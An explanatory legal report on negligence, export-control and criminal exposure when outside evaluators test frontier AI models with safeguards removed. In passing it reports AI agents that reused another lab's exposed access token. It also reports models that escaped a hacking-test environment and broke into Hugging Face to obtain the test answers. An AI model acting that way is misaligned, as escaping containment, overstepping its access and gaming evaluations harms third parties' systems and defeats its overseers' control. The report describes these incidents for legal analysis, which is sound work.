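# Legal liability and export controls when outside testers use frontier AI models without safeguards

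## What outside testers are given and why developers worry about the law

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test each model before release to see whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's network. They do much of this testing themselves, but also bring in external evaluators from non-profits, security firms, universities and government institutes. For some tests, the developer gives the evaluator a version of the model that answers dangerous questions instead of refusing them.

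Testing models without safeguards raises legal questions for both developers and testers. A model's answer may contain information that helps someone make a weapon, and American export law restricts sharing some information of that kind with foreign nationals, including colleagues in the same office. Criminal law also restricts some of the same disclosures. If an answer leaks and someone is hurt as a result, the injured person will seek compensation.

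### Unmitigated models

A released model usually has two layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and they run separate filters, often smaller models called classifiers, that read the traffic and block what looks hazardous. An unmitigated model, which laboratories often call "helpful-only", lacks the refusal training, the filters or both. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, uses the term "railfree" in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* only for models with the filters off and no learned refusals. Developers can turn off a filter without changing the model, but removing learned refusals requires a different version of it.

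Testers ask for versions without safeguards because a model that refuses a request may be incapable of the task or merely trained not to attempt it. The difference matters a great deal once somebody finds a way around the training. SecureBio asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software of companies selling synthetic DNA. The launch version refused, but the railfree version set a new high score and reliably found a known, though inconvenient, way past one commercial screening algorithm.

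Refusals also lower scores on less dangerous material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that Astra scored 48.44% on questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, or 63.46% after adjusting for refusals.

Even a helpful-only version gives an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model in two configurations) reports that refusals lowered results in several kinds of biology test, so Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for them. That snapshot still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in it. On two OpenAI biology tests that use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and 0.45, while the ordinary model scored 0.40 and 0.42. The helpful-only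 version therefore adds little on harmless tasks. The reason to use it is to test tasks that the ordinary model refuses, which are also the tasks most likely to produce answers that raise legal concerns.

### How a test runs and what it leaves behind

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is typical of this testing. The developer switches off the model's filters and gives SecureBio access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. SecureBio first asks the model difficult questions and compares its scores with those of human experts. It then sets agentic tasks, in which the model plans, writes code and uses software tools over many steps. Finally, SecureBio's scientists talk to the unfiltered model and judge how much it would help. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes similar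 work at other laboratories, in which evaluators prompt a model to design pathogen sequences and matching laboratory protocols, to engineer harmless organisms as a proxy, and to discuss weapon ideas at length.

Some developers also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform with the model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside suppliers, SepalAI and Mercor, provided the participants, who were contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In a trial like this, sensitive drafts are spread across several organisations before anyone has written a report.

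The evaluator then writes up its findings and shows them to the developer, who uses them in deciding whether to release the model and what to fix. By that point the test has produced a good deal of material:

- The prompts. A question from a toxin specialist can carry sensitive information before the model has answered it.
- The answers, along with the model's written reasoning where the tester can see it.
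- Logs and transcripts, which put both in front of everyone who can open the file.
- Whatever an agent builds, such as code, sequence designs or software exploits. When the security firm Irregular tested Astra, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.
- Experts' notes and the unredacted report.
- Examples that the tester hands to the developer's engineers so that they can improve the safeguards. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, this step can pass on controlled information too, meaning information that needs an export licence for some recipients.
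- Effects on other people's computers. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside internet providers. UK AISI considered these actions unsanctioned, OpenAI reports.

Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai have all stated that they neither log nor keep outside testers' prompts or the model's replies, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. This is meant to protect the testers' questions, but it also means that testers may hold the only full record of what the model produced and would be the ones to hand it over if a court or an agency asked.

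### Who has received unmitigated models

The public record consists of system cards, evaluators' reports and two compilations by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The first, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), relies heavily on companies' replies to a survey. The second, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), adds detail from later system cards.

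| Developer and model | Outside testers | Fullest access on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude (2025) | Contractors from SepalAI and Mercor | Safeguards removed | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Nine named bodies, among them SecureBio, METR and UK AISI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed | Filters off | Future of Life Institute |
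| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | One named, a Chinese state academy | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | "External researchers" | Reduced-refusal versions, with filters off for biology and chemistry | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | SecureBio | Railfree version, filters off | SecureBio |
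| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Helpful-only version for biology, filters off | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Unnamed evaluators; outside expert panels | Versions without harmlessness training | Anthropic |

The 2025 survey entries give the highest level of access that a company granted to anyone, so the GPT-5 row does not mean that all nine testers had a helpful-only model. Anthropic's card does not show which evaluators received which version. Still, OpenAI routinely shares unmitigated or partly unmitigated versions of its models, and has done so for at least four models since 2025. Google DeepMind is the only company in the table that removed the filters but went no further.

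Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access. The code's examples of such access include access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Anthropic names the code as one of the regimes behind the compliance framework it uses when engaging outside testers.

### How far the law holds access back

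The law is only one possible reason for developers to limit access to an unmitigated model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) name two main challenges in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The first is security, because an evaluator might leak trade secrets or expose weaknesses in the safeguards, and in an extreme case a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. The second is capacity, because company staff have to set up and supervise the access. They do not list liability, and they discuss law only as a means of protection, through non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement.

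That omission is only weak evidence that the law doesn't matter, because Charnock and colleagues worked from published evaluation reports, existing standards, the research literature and discussions with experts, and companies seldom publish what their lawyers tell them. But it suggests that people who study access professionally don't see liability as the obvious obstacle.

Bloomfield and colleagues, a law professor and two lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, take nearly the opposite view, at least about export controls. Their argument is largely about timing. Showing certain biological information to a foreign expert can require a government licence, even if the expert is in San Francisco. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their evaluations within weeks. Actual testing windows strengthen their argument. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit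 that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5 before its release. An evaluator who applied for a licence on the first day of either test would probably have received it after the test ended. The company must then delay its release, leave the foreign expert out or risk a violation.

Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so an evaluator with a stable staff could apply once, well before any particular test. This helps much less when a developer wants a specialist at short notice.

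According to Bloomfield and colleagues, OpenAI itself listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a submission to the White House science office from its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI would benefit from looser rules. Bloomfield and colleagues, who are arguing for reform, don't name any test that the law stopped or any tester whom an agency penalised.

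Companies' later conduct is evidence against the strong version of the claim, that American law is what limits access. After sending its submission in October 2025, OpenAI gave outsiders reduced-refusal or helpful-only versions of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. If the strong version were true, American developers would probably share less than a Chinese one, but OpenAI and xAI reported the same top level of access as Z.ai. Google DeepMind shared less than its American competitors, which work under the same export rules. The evidence is a small number of reports, mostly companies' descriptions of their own conduct, but differences in company policy explain it better than a legal bar does.

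Security concerns have visibly affected outside testing. When Astra approached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, OpenAI announced that it would give outside testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. Anthropic thinks that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, can significantly help well-resourced attackers when it has no safeguards, which helps explain the caution.

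The law probably affects the details of a test, such as who joins the team and which questions they ask. A developer could quietly restrict a test to US citizens or drop the questions closest to weapons, and its system card would look much the same, because system cards don't report testers' nationalities or the questions that nobody asked. Evaluators seem to take the law seriously. SecureBio's published principles commit it to following all applicable laws on the advice of counsel, and export control is the only example they give. SecureBio also presented its work to export-control officials through a government advisory committee in 2025, according to its review of that year. Developers have a more recent reason to pay attention. KEYT reported that the Commerce Department imposed an export ban on Anthropic in June 2026, and PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of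 AI Systems* reported that the White House later lifted the restrictions.

The public evidence supports the claim that export law slows some tests and leaves some teams less expert than they could be, though nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. It does not show that law is the main limit on access.

### Four kinds of exposure

Most of that debate concerns export controls, but "liability" covers four different things in this setting, and different people can set each in motion.

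A person who was harmed, or the family of someone who died, can bring a **suit for damages** in civil court against the developer, the evaluator or both, without any official's permission. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index describes a growing number of wrongful-death and self-harm lawsuits against leading AI companies. The news reports it cites concern people who used ChatGPT and Gemini, which are public products. Someone suing over a leaked test answer would have to connect that particular answer to a particular injury.

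**Prosecution** is brought by the government, which in the United States means federal or state prosecutors. They must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most serious crimes, something about what the defendant knew or intended. Individuals can be prosecuted as well as organisations, so a scientist who typed the prompt could personally face prison.

An **administrative penalty** comes from the agency that runs a set of rules. Two agencies matter most here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the technical data about them. Either agency can impose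 fines without a jury and can bar a company from exporting, even if nobody was harmed. A deliberate violation can also lead to prosecution.

**Breach of contract** mostly concerns the parties who signed. OpenAI's testers work under non-disclosure agreements before a release and need its approval to publish what they found in that period. A developer might sue a tester who leaked a transcript. Developers can also owe duties to testers. SecureBio, for example, forbids developers to train their models on its test questions, and a tester might sue a developer who misused its questions.

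A developer and an evaluator can settle a contract claim between themselves and agree in advance which of them will pay if an injured person sues, but their agreement cannot stop prosecutors from bringing charges or an agency from imposing a penalty.

### An example

Suppose an American developer gives a non-profit in London API access to a model without safeguards. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the non-profit has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Its team includes a US citizen, a British citizen in London, and a Canadian and a South African who both work in San Francisco on temporary visas. During the test, the model gives a detailed answer about a toxin that the export rules list by name. The answer goes into a log that all four can open.

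Nobody has been harmed, so nobody can sue for damages yet. If the log leaked and someone used the answer to poison another person, the victim's lawyers would ask how carefully the developer and the non-profit had guarded it. A prosecutor would be more interested in what the team knew and intended when they wrote the prompt. BIS or DDTC would ask what the answer contained, whether it was already public, and who saw it. Citizenship matters only for these export control questions. The developer may need a licence for the Canadian or the South African and not the other, even if the two work together. The non-disclosure agreement governs whether the team may show the log to anyone else, and only the developer and the non-profit can sue over a breach.

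## Claims by people harmed

If the London non-profit's log leaked and someone used the toxin answer to poison another person, the victim or their family would most likely sue for negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In the United States, negligence is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and is mostly judge-made state law. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

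The claimant has to prove five things: (1) the defendant owed a duty of care; (2) the defendant failed to take that care (breach); (3) the failure made a difference to what happened (factual cause); (4) the harm was foreseeable enough, and close enough to the failure, to hold the defendant responsible (legal cause); and (5) the claimant suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate.

### If the log stays secure

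If nobody outside the team ever sees the log, nobody has a claim, because nobody has suffered any damage. This is true even if the developer skipped every background check and the non-profit kept the log on an unencrypted laptop, since negligence law compensates people for injuries and does not punish others for taking risks alone. As far as is publicly known, nearly every test of an unmitigated model has ended without outsiders seeing the log or suffering damage.

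American courts readily award damages for physical injury and property damage, but they compensate purely financial loss or distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without harming anything, so the company has to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. The company currently cannot recover that money under tort law, although the intrusion might be a crime if a person had done it.

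### If someone steals the log

If an outsider steals the log, follows the answer and poisons someone, duty is probably one of the easier elements of a negligence claim to prove. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. The developer created such a risk by removing the safeguards, and so did the non-profit by obtaining the answer and storing it.

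Judges sometimes make an exception to liability, on policy grounds, when the immediate cause of the harm is someone else's crime. In the closest precedent, *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax letters, the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation possessing anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan finds that courts often refuse to make the exception when a criminal has stolen something dangerous from the defendant, at least if the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

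A claim over a stolen log containing a model's answer would be less convincing than one over stolen anthrax, because a thief with instructions still has to obtain materials and do the work successfully. A claim over a stolen copy of an unmitigated model would be closer to the anthrax case, since the thief could keep asking the model questions. The London team has only API access, so it has no copy that could be stolen.

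### How careful a tester has to be

A claimant's chances depend heavily on what the developer and the tester did. Poor vetting, weak security and ignored warnings help a claimant most. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical case very close to outside testing, in which a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release and gives a copy to a trusted third party for testing. A malicious insider there steals the model and uses it to hurt people, and proper checks beforehand would have revealed the problem. He concludes that a court could hold the developer liable in negligence.

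The claimant might add a claim for negligent entrustment, a narrower form of negligence that covers giving something to a person the giver knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The claim fits badly when the tester is a qualified expert under contract, because the developer has good reason to expect careful use. It would fit much better if the developer had learned that a member of the testing team was trying to sell transcripts and left the account open. Even then, entrustment cases traditionally involve physical objects, not API access, and they concern harm done by the person entrusted, whereas here a thief does the harm. Ordinary negligence has neither limit, so entrustment adds little unless the tester deliberately misuses the access.

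There is no settled standard for how testers should store a model's dangerous answers, so a jury would decide what a reasonably careful tester would have done. Industry practice would weigh heavily in that decision. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

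Following the custom is not a complete defence, however. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may therefore already carry legal weight.

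More specific documents, such as OpenAI's recommended security controls for testing partners, would probably matter more in a lawsuit over a test. A non-profit that received such a list and ignored it would have trouble justifying its conduct to a jury, as would a developer that sent the list and never asked whether anyone was following it.

### Connecting the answer to the injury

Factual cause is harder to prove. The claimant must show that the poisoning would probably not have happened without the stolen answer, and the defendants would reply that a determined poisoner could have found similar information in a library. The developer's research may help the claimant, because an uplift trial is designed to answer nearly the same question.

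Records of use also help claimants. Ramakrishnan points out that an API can log what users do, whereas victims of an attack made with a freely downloadable model may struggle to show which model the attacker used. If only the tester kept a log, the claimant would depend on it.

The claimant must also show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If the non-profit failed to encrypt the log but the thief had a team member's password, encryption might have made no difference. Courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A claimant poisoned by someone who used a stolen log would rely on this reasoning,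 because weak security raises the chance of theft.

The best defence for the developer and the non-profit is that the poisoner committed a crime, because a stranger's deliberate act can break the chain of responsibility. Some courts have protected gun makers from claims over misuse even when the makers could foresee it. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend towards allowing this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime.

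An AI developer can hardly say that. People test unmitigated models because they fear misuse, and Ramakrishnan reports that in June 2026 OpenAI announced one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A rule in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, also helps the claimant. If the defendant's conduct was careless because a crime was likely, the crime does not excuse the defendant. States will probably still differ, as they do over guns.

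English courts are more cautious and do not usually hold one person liable for failing to prevent another's crime, but they make exceptions, such as when the defendant created the danger. Someone poisoned in London would have to argue that the non-profit created the danger by asking for the answer and keeping it.

### Test results as evidence

A report on what a model can do without safeguards helps a claimant by showing that the developer knew of a danger, when it found out and who received the warning. This makes later misuse foreseeable. If the developer carried on regardless, the report may also support punitive damages, which courts can add to compensation when a defendant was recklessly indifferent to other people's safety. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of such suits discourages companies from investigating their products and disclosing what they find.

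Developers can also be sued for testing too little. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered in its defence that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

Testing probably helps a frontier developer in court more than it hurts. Companies have publicly promised to look for these dangers and their competitors do so, so a company that stopped would look careless. A bad test result does the most damage when the developer received a clear warning and changed nothing. The disincentive Ramakrishnan describes more likely affects smaller decisions, such as whether to commission one more test or how bluntly to word a finding, but nobody has measured how often.

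Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could give developers a reason to hire outside evaluators. A developer that injured someone would owe extra damages, on top of compensation, if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. Hiring an evaluator would then reduce a developer's legal exposure as well as produce evidence against it.

An injured person who has a report may still need an expert witness to explain it to a jury. Former employees of the laboratories founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many of these founders still hold shares in their old companies. The organisations also depend on the laboratories' goodwill for access. It may therefore be hard to recruit a witness from the small group of people who understand the tests best.

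### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Nobody appears to have sued over a test run by an external evaluator. The closest incident happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself in July 2026. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately reduced their safety refusals. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches in all and notes reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face.

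Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

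The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST is asking for a court order to stop further hacking, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The claim rests on a computer crime statute, and the plaintiff is LASST, not Hugging Face, so the case may do little to clarify how much care a tester owes the public. The rule about autonomy matters more widely because external evaluators also use the model. In California, they could not defend themselves by arguing that an agent acted autonomously, though the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

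The same facts would make an unusual negligence claim. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar scenario in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a capability test, the worm escapes and damages machines around the world, and the company may be liable for poor containment. Breach would be fairly easy to argue against OpenAI because, according to its own technical report, its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The absence of a human criminal between the test and the break-in would also help the claim. Damage would be harder to establish, because the stolen data reportedly consisted of answers to a hacking test and nobody was physically hurt.

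### Liability without carelessness

Two other doctrines could let the claimant recover without proving carelessness. The first is product liability, which covers people injured by a defective product and is strict in some forms. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, though a federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Even if a model is a product, the doctrine applies to businesses that sell it or distribute it commercially, and Ramakrishnan concludes that a copy given privately to a trusted tester falls outside it.

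A claimant could reply that some courts have extended product liability to commercial leases and loans, and that a developer lends out a model for testing as a step towards selling it. The claimant would still have to show a defect, which is hard when the evaluator asked for a model that answers dangerous questions and the model worked as requested.

Developers may be more exposed to claims in the European Union. Its new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether a confidential test counts as such a supply.

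The other doctrine concerns abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even after taking every precaution. Under the latest Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Running an unmitigated model is uncommon at present. Courts generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. That helps a developer that has sold a model more than one that runs the model on its own servers for a tester.

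Other parts of the doctrine are harder to satisfy. Courts look for danger in the activity itself, not in the improper use of what it produces, so the doctrine fits poorly when someone steals a model's answer and uses it to poison a person. The Hugging Face break-in resulted directly from the activity but caused no physical harm. A test would probably have to cause physical harm directly, for example by releasing a worm that disabled hospital equipment and injured patients.

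### Whether the law should go further

Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, wants courts or state legislatures to extend this doctrine, which he calls by its older name, "ultrahazardous", to advanced AI. He argues that some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful a company is, and that under strict liability juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care means. A company that hosts a model and the person using it might each be liable for all the harm that results from "testing or using" it. The London non-profit could therefore owe damages even for a test it had run with reasonable care. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for physical harm.

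Weil, also a law professor, has argued for strict liability since 2024. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues had argued that tort law was useful but secondary to regulation, and Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied that liability should come first. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, at the other end of the debate, considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Weil's *The case for AI liability* (2025) answers him. Frazier's point has some force for outside testing, because so few organisations do the work that a court would find little settled custom to apply.

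According to Ramakrishnan, Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask only whether the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution, so the victim gets nothing if a model does something that nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead with an activity at all can be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A claimant could likewise argue that a hacking test was too dangerous to run on any machine connected to the internet.

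Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. In his example, a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars chooses between a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1% risk of a $5 trillion disaster. Either would bankrupt it under strict liability, so it has no financial reason to choose the smaller one. Under negligence, extra care improves its chance of owing nothing. Most outside evaluators are far smaller, so the damages for a single death could exceed what one of them owns.

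His other objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, even though much of the benefit goes to other people. Weil proposes subsidising the beneficial work separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would help, because the company would still avoid whichever activity carried the liability. This seems right for testing. A grant might keep an evaluator in business, but the evaluator would still have a reason to skip the questions most closely related to weapons, which are the ones most worth asking.

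These arguments make negligence the better rule for tests. However, it leaves victims of a careful test uncompensated, which is a real drawback if the harm is large. In 2024 Ramakrishnan favoured building on tort law and thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he no longer thinks lawsuits are enough and now considers regulation urgent because dangerous capabilities are emerging.

### Dividing responsibility

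In the case of the stolen log, the non-profit is the more obvious defendant, because it held the log and was in the best position to protect it. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the claimant need not sue the scientist who left the file open. The developer is not usually liable for the carelessness of an independent organisation, apart from some exceptions for especially dangerous work. The claimant would therefore try to show that the developer was itself at fault, for example because it failed to check the non-profit's security or ignored an earlier leak. If the thief took the answer from the developer's servers instead, the developer would be the more obvious defendant, and the claimant would need to find fault with the non-profit's own conduct to sue it as well.

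A jury that finds both of them careless will usually divide the fault in percentages and may assign a share to the poisoner as well. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Many states have limited that rule. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but for pain and suffering each defendant pays only its own share.

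Suppose a California jury awards $4 million for economic losses and $6 million for pain and suffering, and assigns 60% of the fault to the poisoner, 30% to the non-profit and 10% to the developer. If the poisoner and the non-profit have no money, the developer owes the full $4 million plus 10% of the $6 million, or $4.6 million. A contract between the developer and the non-profit may determine which of them ultimately bears that cost, but it does not reduce what the victim can claim. If the jury had found that the developer took reasonable care, the developer would owe nothing and the victim would have a judgment against two defendants who could not pay.

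## Criminal laws on weapons information and illegal images

A prosecutor, unlike someone suing for damages, can act before anyone suffers harm. The toxin answer in the London non-profit's log could in principle be evidence of a crime on the day the model wrote it. Whether it is depends mainly on what the testers knew and intended. American weapons laws mostly punish people who intend to help an attack or know they are helping one. Other laws punish people for sharing or holding the material, and an honest purpose gives less protection against those.

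| Law | State of mind the prosecutor must prove | Longest sentence (first offence) |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 842(p): weapons instructions | Intent that they serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | 20 years |
| US, section 175: biological weapons | Knowing conduct, for use as a weapon | Life |
| US, section 229: chemical weapons | Knowing conduct | Death, if someone dies |
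| US, section 2339A: support for terrorist crimes | Knowledge or intent that the support will serve a listed crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| US, section 2339B: support for terrorist organisations | Knowledge of what the organisation is | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| US, Atomic Energy Act: sharing nuclear weapons data | Intent to injure the US or benefit a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will do so | Life with intent, otherwise 10 years |
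| UK, section 58: information useful to terrorists | Knowledge of the kind of material, but no terrorist purpose | 15 years |
| US, section 2252A: possessing child sexual abuse images | Knowledge of what the images show | 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 |

### Offences that require intent or knowledge

Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code is the closest American law to a ban on weapons instructions. According to the official text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, it covers teaching someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about making or using one "by any means". The information need only concern manufacture or use "in part", so a tester who sends a colleague a model's answer about making a toxin has probably done the act that the law describes.

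The crime also requires that the sender either intends someone to use the information in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to. A tester who shares an answer so that a colleague can score it has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Prosecutors do use this law. The *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, hosted by Counsel Stack, concerns a defendant named Coronado, whom they charged under the intent provision. He was already in prison for a conviction connected with his attempts to sabotage a mountain lion hunt. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case against a scientist following a developer's test plan.

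The biological weapons law, section 175, mostly covers physical things. It punishes people who knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, and a written answer is none of these. It also punishes anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation do so. Instructions could count as help, but a tester who shares them for scoring isn't knowingly helping anyone build a weapon. The statute treats "bona fide research" as a peaceful purpose, and Congress attached a note saying it did not intend to restrain peaceful science.

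Evaluators take on more legal risk when they check a model's answers in a laboratory. Section 175 separately makes it a crime to knowingly possess an agent or toxin of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, even without proof of a plan to use it as a weapon. A team that made far more of a toxin than its experiment needed would have to explain the quantity. Section 175b also makes it a crime to transfer certain dangerous agents to someone the sender has "reasonable cause to believe" is not registered to hold them, so a sender could break the law through carelessness. Evaluators who use harmless substitutes avoid both risks.

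The chemical weapons law, section 229, has a wider rule on helpers, covering anyone who knowingly assists any person, "in any way", to make or obtain a chemical weapon. The definition of a chemical weapon in Justia's *1999 US Code* (1999) excludes toxic chemicals that the holder intends for a permitted purpose, if the type and quantity fit that purpose. The Attorney General can also seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation, and the government then only has to prove that a violation is more likely than not.

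The laws on material support for terrorism apply more directly to information. Section 2339A forbids supporting someone while knowing or intending that the support will help them commit a listed crime, including violations of sections 175 and 229. Support includes "expert advice or assistance", defined as help derived from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. A detailed answer about a toxin fits that definition well, and access to an unmitigated model could count as a service. Again, an honest tester lacks the required knowledge or intent.

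Section 2339B is easier to violate. It forbids knowingly giving support to a foreign organisation that the US government has designated as terrorist, and the giver only has to know about the designation or about the organisation's terrorism. A member of the London team who sent the log to a friend in such an organisation could be guilty even if she believed the friend was merely curious and expected no attack. Even if she is a foreigner and sent the log from London, American courts would have jurisdiction if she later entered the United States. Doyle (2023), in *Terrorist Material Support*, ranks these provisions among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism laws.

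### Facts that would change the position

An honest tester's legal risk rises sharply if she learns that a colleague intends harm. If he tells her that he wants to use the model's answer about a toxin to hurt somebody, everything she sends him afterwards falls under section 842(p). Deliberately avoiding the truth gives her little protection, because American courts treat that as a form of knowledge. A developer that ignored a report of such a plan would have a similar problem.

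Investigators can also misread test records. To find out whether a model helps attackers, testers often pose as attackers, so a transcript may appear to show a scientist saying that he plans to poison people. Role-playing for an experiment is not a crime, but an investigator who found only the transcript would have reason to worry. A dated test plan that lists the role-play prompts would quickly resolve that concern, so evaluators have good reason to write the plan before testing and keep it with the log.

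### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls a category of information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) or the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes data the government has declassified or formally removed.

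Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the “born secret” doctrine, information about nuclear weapons, called Restricted Data, is classified from the moment anyone creates it. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

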